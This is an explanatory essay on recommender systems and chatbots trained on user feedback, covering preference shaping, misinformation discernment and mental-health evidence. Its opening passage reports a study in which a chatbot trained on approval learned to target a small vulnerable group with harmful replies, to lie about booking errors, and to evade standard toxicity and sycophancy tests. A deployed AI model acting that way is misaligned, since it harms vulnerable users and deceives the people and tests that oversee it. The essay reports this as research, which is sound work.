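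Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. The prompts described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful replies while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

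The model could identify the susceptible 2 per cent of users from their descriptions, so it could please them with harmful replies without displeasing anyone else. Giving everyone the same harmful reply would have lost it the approval of the other 98 per cent. Such behaviour hardly affects average figures because so few users are susceptible. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored the same as the original.

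The researchers tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This had little effect even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data, although it improved the model's test scores. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. That helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about errors and started talking users out of booking.

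Most of this behaviour exploited weaknesses that users already had. Each therapy conversation was a single exchange, so the model could not gain by changing a user first. The risky-advice setting comes closer to Russell's claim, because there the model could earn better ratings later by persuading a hesitant user to try something harmful. But it could do so only because the simulation gave such users a good experience afterwards, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, perhaps because training became unstable.

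The experiment shows that a model trained on approval can find a small vulnerable group without long-term planning, but not how many real users give such feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, provides some evidence on that. The chatbots' developers found that users often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common, so a model that maximised thumbs up would learn to flatter. They therefore did not train directly on these ratings and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

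*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) takes the opposite view for a video recommender. Its developers argue that live feedback reflects what users really prefer and is harder to game than a model that predicts their reactions. In A/B tests, training on live feedback raised watch time by 0.61 per cent, compared with 0.54 per cent for training on predicted reactions. These gains don't show which view is right, because a recommender that made people easier to keep watching would also raise watch time.

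*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalised system gradually shapes a user's wishes to suit its own objectives while appearing to serve those wishes. This is Russell's worry applied to chatbots, and so far the argument lacks direct evidence.

### Does this happen to real people?

Several people in AI safety accept that a capable enough system would behave as Russell describes, but doubt that real feeds do. One of them reviewed the most widely read arguments about harmful recommenders and found them unconvincing, though they allowed that better ones might exist.

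Their doubts are partly about how far ahead recommenders plan. The ranking formulas published by X and YouTube score an item mainly by the response to that item, which leaves little room for planning. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally been short-sighted, but that training for long-term engagement was becoming more common. Facebook, for instance, has decided when to send notifications using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect reward over time. But a system that times notifications has much less influence over people's politics than one that chooses their news.

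Another reason for doubt is that people are hard to change. Any gain from making a user more predictable may be tiny compared with the gain from matching her present tastes, and too small for a system to detect among the noise in her clicks. The five-item example avoids this problem by giving each extreme item a 50 per cent chance of changing her. With a 1 per cent chance, always showing extreme items overtakes always showing balanced ones only after 89 items. Some people scroll past that many in an evening, so a weak influence could still produce a gain. But the system would have to detect that gain in data from users who also change for many other reasons, and some real users would change back.

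Sceptics also distinguish changing a person's preferences from giving her new information. A person who discovers a YouTube channel may predictably click on its next ten videos, so a system that optimises for future clicks has an incentive to show it to her. She may have wanted such a channel all along, so showing it to her need not have changed her preferences.

Direct evidence that recommenders change the people who use them is limited. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in which the ratings a recommender displayed influenced the ratings people then gave. These experiments measured immediate reactions, which may not last. In the experiment on X with nearly 5,000 participants, the algorithmic feed moved users towards more conservative political positions. This suggests that a ranking can shift attitudes, but drift could produce the same result.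 The experiment doesn't show that the shift increased engagement on X, or that training had favoured the shift for that reason.

To establish drift, researchers would randomly assign new users to different rankings for several months. Before and after that period, they would ask all of these users, including those who had quit the app, to choose from the same set of items outside it. Including people who quit would show whether individuals had changed or only the mix of users. If the groups then got the same feed for a while, researchers could see whether any difference in their choices lasted.

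Such an experiment would need about 33,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 30 to 31 per cent in the share of people who choose an extreme item. A large platform could manage that easily, but few university researchers could.

A company could test for selection by checking whether the winning versions in its past A/B tests changed users' tastes more than losing versions that started with the same click rate. It would need measurements of taste that don't depend on the feed being tested, which ordinary engagement logs may not contain.

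Planning is the easiest of the three to isolate, because an operator can give two groups the same system with different horizons. If Russell is right, the long-horizon version should change people's tastes more, and it should more often show items that they are unlikely to click on now but that make later clicks more likely. A large experiment that found no such difference would be strong evidence against planning in the system tested, although drift and selection could still be changing its users.

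## Whether a system rewarded for traffic can teach people to tell fact from fiction

A feed that can shift what people want might also change how well they judge what is true. Researchers measure this ability as discernment, which is how much more readily a person believes or shares true items than false ones. Someone who shares 50 per cent of the true headlines they see and 30 per cent of the false ones has a sharing discernment of 20 points. Someone who shares everything, or nothing, has a sharing discernment of zero.

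There is an argument that a system rewarded for traffic can't raise this number. People learn to tell two things apart when they get different feedback for each. If a teacher gave every sum full marks, right or wrong, her pupils wouldn't learn to add. Traffic is feedback of this kind, because a true story and a false one that draw the same responses get the same score under the scoring formula, and the person who posts them sees the same reaction to both. Most readers get no feedback. The man with the diet videos never finds out that they are false, and nothing in the objective favours telling him.

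Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread*, start from research in which false posts drew at least as many likes and retweets as reliable ones. They infer that users have little reason to use their knowledge of what is true when they share posts.

If false stories are as appealing as true ones, a feed neither improves nor worsens users' ability to tell them apart. If false stories are more appealing, the feed misleads users. They may well be more appealing, because a fabricator can invent whatever people would most like to pass on, while a reporter has to work with what happened. Suppose 4 readers in 100 share a true report and 6 in 100 share an invented version that is more novel or more infuriating. The system then gains 50 per cent more shares by showing the invention, and anyone who posts both kinds learns that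 inventions do better.

The argument is weaker where people can check a claim for themselves. A navigation app that invented roads would soon lose its users, so a reward for user traffic encourages accuracy there. It encourages accuracy much less for claims about a distant war or the long-term effects of a vaccine, which few readers can ever check.

### What ranking does to the falsehoods people believe

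In the opening example, people share true items more often than false ones, so a system that maximises shares would favour true items up to a point. But the system ranks individual items, and some falsehoods are much more convincing than others.

Suppose the catalogue holds 100 true and 100 false items. Users share half of the true items 60 per cent of the time and the other half 40 per cent of the time, for an average of 50 per cent. They share 25 of the false items 60 per cent of the time and the other 75 only 20 per cent of the time, for an average of 30 per cent. A feed with room for 75 items will show all those shared 60 per cent of the time, which are 50 true items and 25 false ones.

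Ranking by shares has cut the proportion of false items in the feed from a half to a third without using any information about which items are true. It relied on users' existing ability to tell true items from false ones. But users can't distinguish the remaining false items from true ones. They share both kinds 60 per cent of the time, so their discernment within the feed is zero, and the feedback gives them no information they could use to improve it.

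### The price of a lesson

If the operator adds a lesson that halves the sharing of false items and leaves the sharing of true ones unchanged, discernment in the opening example rises from 20 to 35 points. In a feed with equal numbers of true and false items, total sharing falls from 80 to 65 per 200 items, a drop of about 19 per cent. The lesson would therefore fail an A/B test that measured success by the number of shares.

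The loss depends heavily on how much of the feed is false:

| False items in the feed | Fall in shares caused by the lesson | Extra visits needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.8% | 23% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The last column shows one way the lesson could make up for any traffic it loses. People who trust a feed may come back to it more often, although a test lasting a few weeks could easily miss such a slow effect.

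The operator could also make up the loss with true items. In the 75-item feed, the lesson cuts total sharing from 45 to 37.5, because users now share the 25 convincing falsehoods only 30 per cent of the time. The system then replaces those falsehoods with 25 of the less popular true items, which users share 40 per cent of the time. Sharing rises to 40, still 11 per cent below its original level. It would recover fully only if the catalogue contained spare true items as appealing as the falsehoods had been before the lesson.

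Some real interventions have this drawback. *Impact of Social Reference Cues on Misinformation Sharing on Social Media* tested warning flags on health misinformation, along with cues about what other users did. Flags alone reduced the sharing of misinformation, but people also shared fewer ordinary tweets, and their discernment did not improve. Only the combination of a flag and a social cue improved discernment, and people in that group shared about half as much misinformation as those who saw neither.

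Teaching people to tell fact from fiction doesn't have to reduce sharing overall. In *I Think This News Is Accurate*, participants who were asked to endorse the accuracy of news shared less fake news and more real news. The evidence for the increase was borderline in one of the experiments, but even if real-news sharing stayed the same, a platform would lose only the shares of fake news.

### Deciding what to share

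People are often better at telling true claims from false ones than their sharing suggests. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) found that American adults were far worse at separating true from false claims when deciding what to share than when asked directly whether the claims were accurate. People probably choose what to share partly for other reasons, such as whether it is funny or supports their side.

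In *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment*, Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023) asked whether deciding what to share also affects how people judge truth. They showed 3,157 Americans true and false headlines about politics and COVID-19. Some participants judged only accuracy, while others also said whether they would share each headline, either before or after judging it. Considering whether to share could have worsened people's judgement, or improved it by making them think harder about truth before sharing a story under their own name.

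According to MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy*, participants who answered the sharing question first were 35 per cent worse at telling true headlines from false ones than those who thought only about accuracy. Participants who answered it straight after each accuracy judgement were 18 per cent worse. For example, if the accuracy-only group accepted true headlines 30 percentage points more often than false ones, a 35 per cent loss would reduce that gap to about 20 points.

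David Rand, one of the researchers, attributes the result to distraction. Nobody in the experiment received likes, and no algorithm ranked the headlines, so the result doesn't show what people learn from a system rewarded for traffic. It does suggest that feeds make it harder to teach people to tell fact from fiction, because they constantly prompt people to consider sharing. The experiment measured only the immediate effect. People who think about sharing all day might become worse judges over time, or they might get used to the distraction.

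*Tokenization of social media engagements increases the sharing of false (and other)* reports an experiment in which some participants could earn tokens for the engagement their posts received. They were about nine percentage points more likely to say they would share misinformation than participants who could earn nothing, and they were also more willing to share other news. When the researchers added possible penalties for sharing misinformation, the increase fell to about four points. This fits the argument, because theаward of tokens did not depend on whether a post was true, while the penalties did.

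Over time, such rewards may turn sharing into a habit. In *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) showed people 16 true and false headlines formatted as Facebook posts and asked whether they would share each one. Participants also reported how far they shared news automatically or without thinking. Those with stronger habits shared more true and false headlines and discriminated less between them. In the first study, the 15 per cent of participants with the strongest habits accounted for 37 per cent of the false headlines shared.

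This evidence is weaker than it looks. Clearer Thinking's *Report #12*, a 2025 evaluation of the paper, points out that the first three studies did not screen out careless respondents. Someone who clicks at random scores near the middle of the habit scale, which is higher than most people score, and shares true and false headlines equally. A few such respondents could therefore create a link between habit and poor discernment. The first study's "weak habit" group was also a statistical extrapolation, defined by a score of 0.79 on a scale that starts at 1. Ceylan and colleagues reject most of these criticisms and point to the agreement between their studies.

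### Paying people to be accurate

The fourth study by Ceylan and colleagues is the most relevant to what a reward can teach, and Clearer Thinking found fewer and smaller problems with it. The researchers put 601 people through 80 practice rounds. One group earned points for sharing true headlines and not sharing false ones. A second group earned points for doing the opposite, and a third earned nothing. All three groups then saw 16 new headlines, with no rewards, and shared as they normally would.

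| Practice rounds | True headlines shared | False headlines shared | Discernment | All headlines shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for accuracy | 66% | 24% | 42 points | 45% |
| Points for misinformation | 54% | 33% | 21 points | 43.5% |
| No points | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 32% |

The group that had earned points for accuracy had much better discernment, even though the points had stopped. The improvement came entirely from sharing more true headlines, since this group shared false ones exactly as often as the group that had earned nothing. Total sharing was about 41 per cent higher, so the training would have increased engagement.

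Ceylan and colleagues take this as good news for platforms, which could promote truth without losing activity. But the group that had earned points for misinformation also shared about 36 per cent more than the unrewarded group. Sharing seems to have risen because people had earned points for it, whether the points favoured true or false headlines. An operator that counted only shares would see a sharing rate of 45 per cent in one rewarded group and 43.5 per cent in the other, and would have almost no reason to reward accuracy rather than misinformation.

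The researchers also knew which headlines were true, because they had taken the false ones from fact-checkers. A platform would need the same information about millions of posts a day.

Globig and colleagues tried to get it from users, by adding "trust" and "distrust" buttons to the usual "like" and "dislike". In their first experiment, 106 people reacted to 50 true and 50 false posts taken from a fact-checking website. The averages they published imply these rates of use:

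| Button | Used on true posts | Used on false posts |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 22% | 16% |
| Trust | 33% | 23% |
| Dislike | 22% | 25% |
| Distrust | 26% | 42% |

"Distrust" separated false posts from true ones far better than "dislike" did. But people liked true posts about 1.4 times as often as false ones, and the ratio for "trust" was nearly the same. Likes would therefore have given the true posts in this set a modest advantage, contrary to the strict version of the argument, in which people like both kinds equally.

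In the next experiment, 288 people chose which of the same posts to share. After each share, everyone except a control group saw how many people had pressed a particular button. They believed these reactions were live, but the reactions came from the first experiment. People who saw "trust" or "distrust" counts had an average discernment of 18 points, compared with 8.5 for those who saw likes or dislikes and 8.4 for those who saw nothing. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they shared. In a third experiment, people who saw both "trust" and "distrust" counts shared 36 per cent of posts, compared with 30 per cent for those who saw likes and dislikes.

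Globig and colleagues conclude that people adjusted their sharing to earn trust. The similar ratios for "like" and "trust" suggest that the wording also played a part, since a count labelled "trust" reminds people that accuracy matters. If the buttons worked mainly as a reminder, people might stop noticing them after a few weeks.

The buttons changed what people shared more than what they believed. At the end, participants rated the accuracy of the posts from 0 to 100. Those who had seen trust or distrust counts were off by 47.2 points on average, compared with 50.6 for those who had seen likes or dislikes. A person who rated every post at 50 would have been off by 50. The improvement was statistically significant in three of four experiments, but small.

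A live platform would also attract users with something to gain. An angry partisan has a reason to press "distrust" on a true post, which the raters in the experiment did not. Reputation can work in other ways too. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment and reduce engagement with misinformation* describes a simulated platform that gave people information about the credibility of sources and a social norm against spreading falsehoods. Both rely on people's wish to avoid looking unreliable, so part of the reward for sharing depends on truth.

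All these experiments measured what people said or did on imitation platforms. *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys correlates with actual sharing on Twitter* makes this less of a weakness, because it found that people's stated intentions to share headlines are some guide to which ones circulate.

### Does engagement help false news travel?

The best-known evidence that false stories spread more readily than true ones comes from old data. *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 fact-checked stories that circulated on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, and the false stories were more novel. *Social media and the spread of misinformation*, a 2025 review, still gives this pattern as a reason misinformation does well on social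 platforms.

Juul and Ugander (2021) later narrowed the finding by reanalysing the data to compare true and false stories that had reached the same number of people. Most of the differences in how they spread, such as speed and the length of retweet chains, disappeared. False stories reached more people because each reader was somewhat more likely to pass them on. The data also covered only stories that fact-checkers had chosen to examine, which leaves out most news that nobody disputes.

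For most of the period studied, Twitter showed posts in chronological order, so the false stories owed much of their success to the people who retweeted them. An engagement-based ranking could add to this advantage by showing more people the stories that get more retweets.

In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) model this loop between users and ranking. The ranking determines which items people see, their likes and shares feed back into the ranking, and the platform decides how much weight those reactions receive. In the model, giving likes and shares more weight raises engagement but also increases misinformation. Germano and colleagues show that a tax on social interactions could weaken the platform's incentive to set the weight high.

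They used surveys from Italy and the United States to study Facebook's 2018 change to favour "meaningful social interactions", and concluded that it contributed to more extreme and more hostile politics. This evidence from real users is about polarisation, so the model's claim about misinformation still rests on theory.

D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, tested two links in the loop. In two experiments, they asked 370 Americans to pick one article from a list of ten on each of four topics, such as immigration and vaccination. They put the articles in random order, and for 204 of the participants they also displayed numbers of likes and shares that they had assigned at random. In their model, the probability that a person clicks on article *n* is

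P(*n*) = exp(*U*ₙ) / Σₘ exp(*U*ₘ), with *U*ₙ = *a*ₙ + β(10 − *r*ₙ) + γ ln *e*ₙ

Here *a*ₙ is how well the article's political slant suits the reader, *r*ₙ is its place in the list and *e*ₙ is the number of likes or shares shown. The sum in the denominator runs over all ten articles. The parameters β and γ measure how strongly people respond to position and popularity.

Among those who saw the numbers, articles at the top received 17.8 per cent of clicks and those at the bottom 7.8 per cent, or about 10 per cent more clicks for each place gained. Articles with the most likes received 21 per cent of clicks and those with the fewest 7.2 per cent. The two effects multiply in the model, so an article at the top with the most likes would get nearly seven times as many clicks as an equally suitable article at the bottom with the fewest.

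The researchers had assigned the numbers to articles at random, but people followed them anyway. On a live platform, an early burst of likes gives an article a larger number and a better position, which bring more clicks. An appealing article can benefit from this before anyone has checked it, whether it is true or false. D'Ignazi and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they exaggerated the differences between high and low numbers to make them easier to notice.

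Ranking seems to affect what people read much more than how far they trust it, at least in a single sitting. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people imitation Reddit pages with the same ten posts in different orders. Moving a post from the top to the lower half of the page cut the odds that someone would choose to read it by about 40 per cent, but made no significant difference to whether people thought it was exaggerated or misleading. Unlike D'Ignazi and colleagues, Chan and colleagues also found no significant effect of visible popularity, perhaps because all the posts came from Reddit's page of popular posts.

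### Lessons from outside the objective

An operator can add a lesson to a feed without changing what the ranking maximises. The simplest is an accuracy prompt, which might ask a user to rate the accuracy of one headline before she scrolls on. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* explains the reasoning behind such prompts, which is that people who can recognise a false story and don't want to share one may still share it because their attention is on something else.

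Accuracy prompts have a small effect, though percentages can make it sound large. The 2022 pooled analysis *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* measured willingness to share headlines on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a prompt, willingness was 0.053 higher for true headlines than for false ones. Prompts widened this gap by 0.038, a 72 per cent increase but less than 4 per cent of the scale. Willingness to share false headlines fell by 10 per cent.

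Those figures also imply that accuracy prompts hardly changed willingness to share true headlines, so total willingness to share fell by about 4 per cent in an equal mix of true and false items. It would barely have fallen in a feed where only 1 per cent of items were false. Accuracy prompts therefore reduce sharing very little in an ordinary feed.

Ceylan and colleagues note that discernment rose 2.8-fold after a prompt in one early report but 1.4-fold in a later replication, and they suggest that the effects soon fade. They also argue that thinking about accuracy doesn't deter habitual sharers, but their own data don't support this. Clearer Thinking points out that habitual sharers in the study shared 30 per cent of false headlines without the accuracy task and 22 per cent with it, while they shared 42 per cent of true headlines either way.

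In *Social media*, a commentary on the experiment by Epstein and colleagues, Reyna (2023) writes that a focus on accuracy helps people recognise what they already know. On that view, a prompt removes a distraction but teaches nothing new, so it can't help someone who sincerely believes a false claim. Nor does it help with people who knowingly share false claims, which Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2024), in *Self-certification*, regard as a serious limit on methods that ask people to think about truth.

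Prebunking comes closer to teaching because it shows people how a manipulative technique works, such as a false choice between two options, before they encounter it. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) ran short videos of this kind as paid advertisements on YouTube and tested viewers within a day. Viewers were about 5 per cent better at recognising the techniques than people who had not seen the videos.

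Community Notes on X attaches corrections to individual posts. Volunteers write the notes, and a note appears publicly once people who usually disagree have rated it as helpful. Such agreement is a better guide to truth than popularity, although people who agree across political lines can still be wrong. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that a note cut further reposts of a post by a little under half. The reduction over the post's whole life was much smaller, because notes usually arrive after most of the sharing.

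A note that halves an item's reposts also halves the item's contribution to any score that counts reposts. A system that controlled whether notes appeared and was optimised only for this score would hide them. The notes appear because the company has put them outside the ranking system's control, and the company can also remove them.

### How many people need the lesson?

Some researchers think the discussion exaggerates the problem. Budak and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, argue that most people see little false content and that exposure is concentrated in a small group who look for it. *The cultural ecology of social media* (2026) adds that flagged misinformation is a tiny fraction of what circulates online, and that falsehoods from public figures and traditional media can do more damage.

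If they are right, a typical user has little to learn from a lesson about false news, and a feed without one does her little harm. The low average is a poorer guide to what people in the small group see. If 30 per cent of the items are false in the feeds of 1 per cent of users, and 0.1 per cent are false in everyone else's, the average across all users is only about 0.4 per cent. A personalised system tends to produce this kind of concentration, because it sends false items to the people who click on them.

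If the heavily exposed users share true and false items at the rates in the opening example, the lesson that halves false sharing would reduce their shares by about 10 per cent and shares across the whole platform by about 0.1 per cent. A company could therefore teach the lesson without giving up much revenue, although an automated optimiser would still not be rewarded for choosing it. These users may well share false items more readily than the example assumes, which would make the reduction in shares somewhat larger.

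People also wanted false stories long before feeds existed, and those who look for them may find them under any ranking. *The cultural ecology of social media* questions whether exposure changes beliefs at all. Propaganda rarely changes people's minds, and a good argument from someone they trust is more likely to. A man who already distrusts vaccines may share a false story about them because it expresses what he thinks.

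This objection counts strongly against the claim that feeds create false beliefs on a large scale, but less against the claim that they can't correct them. If people change their minds mainly through good arguments from those they trust, a single label or prompt probably won't persuade someone who distrusts vaccines either. Demand for conspiracy theories also varies in strength. Someone who searches for them would find them anyway, but someone who only clicks when one appears depends much more on what the feed shows.

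It may also be unreasonable to expect a feed to teach at all. Nobody blames a telephone company for failing to correct its customers' mistakes, and many people would object if a platform decided what is true. Cristianini and colleagues ask whether a company should have to stop fake news from circulating on a system it can't steer. They leave that question open, and they don't settle who else would be responsible.

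A telephone company, however, doesn't choose which calls its customers receive. A recommender selects a few dozen items out of millions, so it affects which falsehoods people see even if its operator takes no view on what is true. Someone can reasonably think the operator has no duty to educate anyone and still expect it not to give a false story extra reach because the story is exciting. A platform can meet that weaker expectation without ruling on every claim. For example, giving reshares less weight would reduce the advantage of whatever spreads fastest, true or false, though it would also slow down urgent and accurate news.

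## How ranking could harm mental health, and what the evidence shows

A feed can also harm people without showing them anything false. A girl who sees fifty genuine photographs of very thin models in a week may come to dislike her own body. Researchers have long disagreed about whether social media damages mental health, but most of their studies compare heavy users with light users, which can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the rest of the platform.

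### Four routes from a feed to distress

The most familiar way ranking could harm mental health is through compulsive use. Someone keeps scrolling after she wanted to stop, and feels worse for having lost the evening. The earlier estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use suggests that compulsive use is common, but it doesn't measure the effect on people's moods. Ranking contributes by picking the items that are hardest to leave. Notifications and endless scrolling also contribute, and a chronological feed can have both.

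Time on a feed can also replace sleep or time with other people, which could leave someone tired or lonely even if she enjoyed every post. The harm depends on what she gives up, and watching an hour less television probably does her little harm. Ranking contributes only to the extent that it lengthens her visits.

Social comparison depends more on what the posts show. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) suggest a model in which all users compare themselves with the median member of their group. If users understood that their friends post only their best moments, they could work out where they really stood, and about half would be pleased and half disappointed. If they took the posts at face value, they would place themselves too low, and more than half would be disappointed. Any feed allows such comparisons, but ranking can make them less favourable to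 the user by selecting again from what friends have already selected. If a friend posts twenty pictures and the feed shows only the two with the most likes, the user compares her ordinary week with those two.

The remaining route to harm is that the system repeatedly shows posts about self-harm or extreme dieting to someone who lingers on them. This route depends on personalised ranking far more than the others do. A purely chronological feed shows her such posts only if the accounts she follows publish or share them, whereas a recommender can find them across the whole platform without her asking.

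### How distress can train a feed

Suppose a girl who has had a bad month stops at a post about hating one's body. She doesn't like or share it, but she looks at it for six seconds instead of her usual four. The system logs the time but not the reason. At the next update, the model predicts slightly longer viewing of similar posts, both for her and for people with similar histories. This raises the posts' scores, so she sees more of them. She then has more occasions to linger, which strengthens the prediction. If the posts also lower her mood, she may linger even longer.

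A small model shows how fast this could go. Each week, a feed shows distressing posts and other posts in proportion to the viewing time that each kind drew the week before. Let *x* be the share of distressing posts, and *r* the time she spends on one of them divided by the time she spends on any other post. The share in the following week is then

*x*′ = *rx* / (*rx* + 1 − *x*)

The ratio of distressing posts to other posts grows by a factor of *r* every week. The table compares three users, who all start with a 3.3 per cent share of distressing posts. The first spends equal time on every post (*r* = 1). The second looks at distressing posts 1.5 times as long as at others (*r* = 1.5). The third also starts at *r* = 1.5, but her mood worsens and *r* rises by 0.1 each week.

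| Weeks | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 | *r* rises from 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 10.3% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 20.6% | 32.3% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 66.3% | 96.0% |

The percentages are not a forecast, because real feeds limit repetition and weigh many other signals. Most people also tire of a subject, which would bring *r* below 1 and make the share fall. She could also press "Not interested", although someone who can't look away may not think to.

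The middle column matters most for interpreting the evidence. There, the posts do the girl no harm, but their share still triples in three weeks because looking at them longer is enough for the model to show her more. A study could therefore find that unhappy teenagers see far more distressing posts than others do, even if the posts have no effect on their unhappiness. The last column adds that effect, and the main dispute is whether it exists.

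The same loop can help people. If a gay teenager in a small town lingers on coming-out stories, the recommender will show him more of them, and they may help him more than anything else he sees that day.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

To test for this loop, researchers would need to change the ranking and keep the rest of the platform the same. The largest causal studies instead changed whether people had access to the platform.

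Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, then expanded to other colleges in stages before opening to the public in September 2006. Braghieri and colleagues collected the opening dates for 775 colleges and combined them with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health, covering 2000 to 2008. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. For example, if an index of poor mental health rose by 0.10 standard deviations at colleges that had just received Facebook and by 0.015 at those without it, they would attribute the difference of 0.085 to Facebook.

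They estimated an effect of 0.085, which they equate with a rise in the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 per cent, or with about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job. The effect was strongest among students whose sex, age and similar characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness.

The results fit social comparison better than the other routes. Students who lived off campus or had credit card debt, and who might feel they compared badly with their peers, suffered more. Students also came to believe their peers drank more, although reported drinking changed much less. The evidence for distraction was weak. The share of students who called the internet or computer games a problem rose by about 5 per cent, which could be due to chance.

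None of this shows what a recommender does, because Facebook had no news feed while spreading through the colleges. Students looked up one another's profiles instead. Braghieri and colleagues list the personalised, ranked feed among later changes whose effects their data can't identify. They suspect that ranking has made the problem worse, which is plausible but remains a conjecture. If they are right about early Facebook, a platform can harm its users without ranking, so harm on a modern platform is not by itself evidence against its recommender.

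Their estimate that five semesters of access to Facebook raised the probability of a depression diagnosis by about 32 per cent may include some use of the first version of the News Feed. Facebook introduced the feed in September 2006. The first colleges joined in spring 2004, so students with five semesters of access must have answered the survey in autumn 2006 or later.

The comparison between colleges also has a weakness, which Dean Eckles describes in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). The first colleges to get Facebook were places like Harvard and Duke, and the last included many community colleges. The method assumes that mental health in both groups would have changed equally without Facebook. But students at the first group of colleges already reported worse mental health before it arrived, by a margin about as large as the estimated effect. When Braghieri and colleagues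 left that group out, the estimate fell to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, so the plausible range ran from slightly below zero to about 0.14.

That range still includes 0.085, as Eckles accepts, and he regards the study as more careful than most in the field. Braghieri and colleagues replied to him that dropping the first group could push the estimate too low, because its students had the longest exposure. They also ran a separate analysis that compared students at the same college in the same term who had spent different lengths of time with Facebook. It doesn't need the assumption Eckles questions, and it also pointed to harm. (Eckles has worked for both Facebook and Twitter, as he discloses.)

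### Paying people to stay away

A randomised experiment avoids the problem of comparing colleges that differ. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations in a sample of about 1,600 people. This was the largest such experiment until Allcott and Gentzkow ran a much bigger one with Meta.

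In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults in the United States, before the 2020 presidential election. They offered a random 27 per cent $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. At the end, everyone reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

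| Improvement, in standard deviations | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Happier | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Less depressed | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Less anxious | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Combined index | 0.060 | 0.041 |

These effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move the median user to about the 52nd percentile of emotional state. By comparison, the average psychological intervention, such as a course of cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness, improves well-being by 0.27 standard deviations. The Instagram result was also no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the 61 outcomes they had measured. Seven earlier experiments in which people abstained for at least a week found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, but they were far smaller, and small experiments produce more extreme results by chance. The largest estimate, 0.47, came from an experiment with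 140 people.

Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users. This fits public worries about young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. Among Facebook users, people over 35 benefited more from leaving.

Phone records from participants who agreed to tracking help distinguish between the possible causes of harm. People who left Instagram spent the freed time on other apps and, on average, gained no time away from their phones, so extra sleep or time with other people can't easily explain why they felt better. People who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes.

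This also limits what the experiment shows about ranking. Participants moved from Instagram to TikTok, YouTube and other services, many of which also rank their content, so the results mostly compare time on some ranked feeds with time on others. If ranked feeds in general lower people's moods, an experiment of this kind will underestimate the harm. If the harm comes instead from Instagram's photographs of other people's lives, the measured effect will have little to do with ranking.

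Another limit is that fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the study. Participants knew they had left a platform with a bad reputation, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The comparison group also took a week off, which reduced this problem but did not remove it. Participants' friends stayed on the platform, so the benefits of leaving may have come with the fear of missing out that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students.

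Meta had run a smaller test of its own, also in 2020. *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, describes a study with the survey firm Nielsen, code-named Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the work and did not publish it. The account comes from filings by American school districts suing the company, so Meta's opponents chose the extracts.

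Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, implied that the study, Project Mercury, had failed to rule out the effect of participants' expectations, Fast Company reports. Some employees had disagreed with the company's view at the time. Stone's objection is reasonable for a study based on a week's abstention and self-reported moods, but the published experiments had similar findings. The press accounts give no effect sizes, so Project Mercury is more useful for judging Meta's candour than for estimating harm.

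### What unhappy teenagers saw on Instagram

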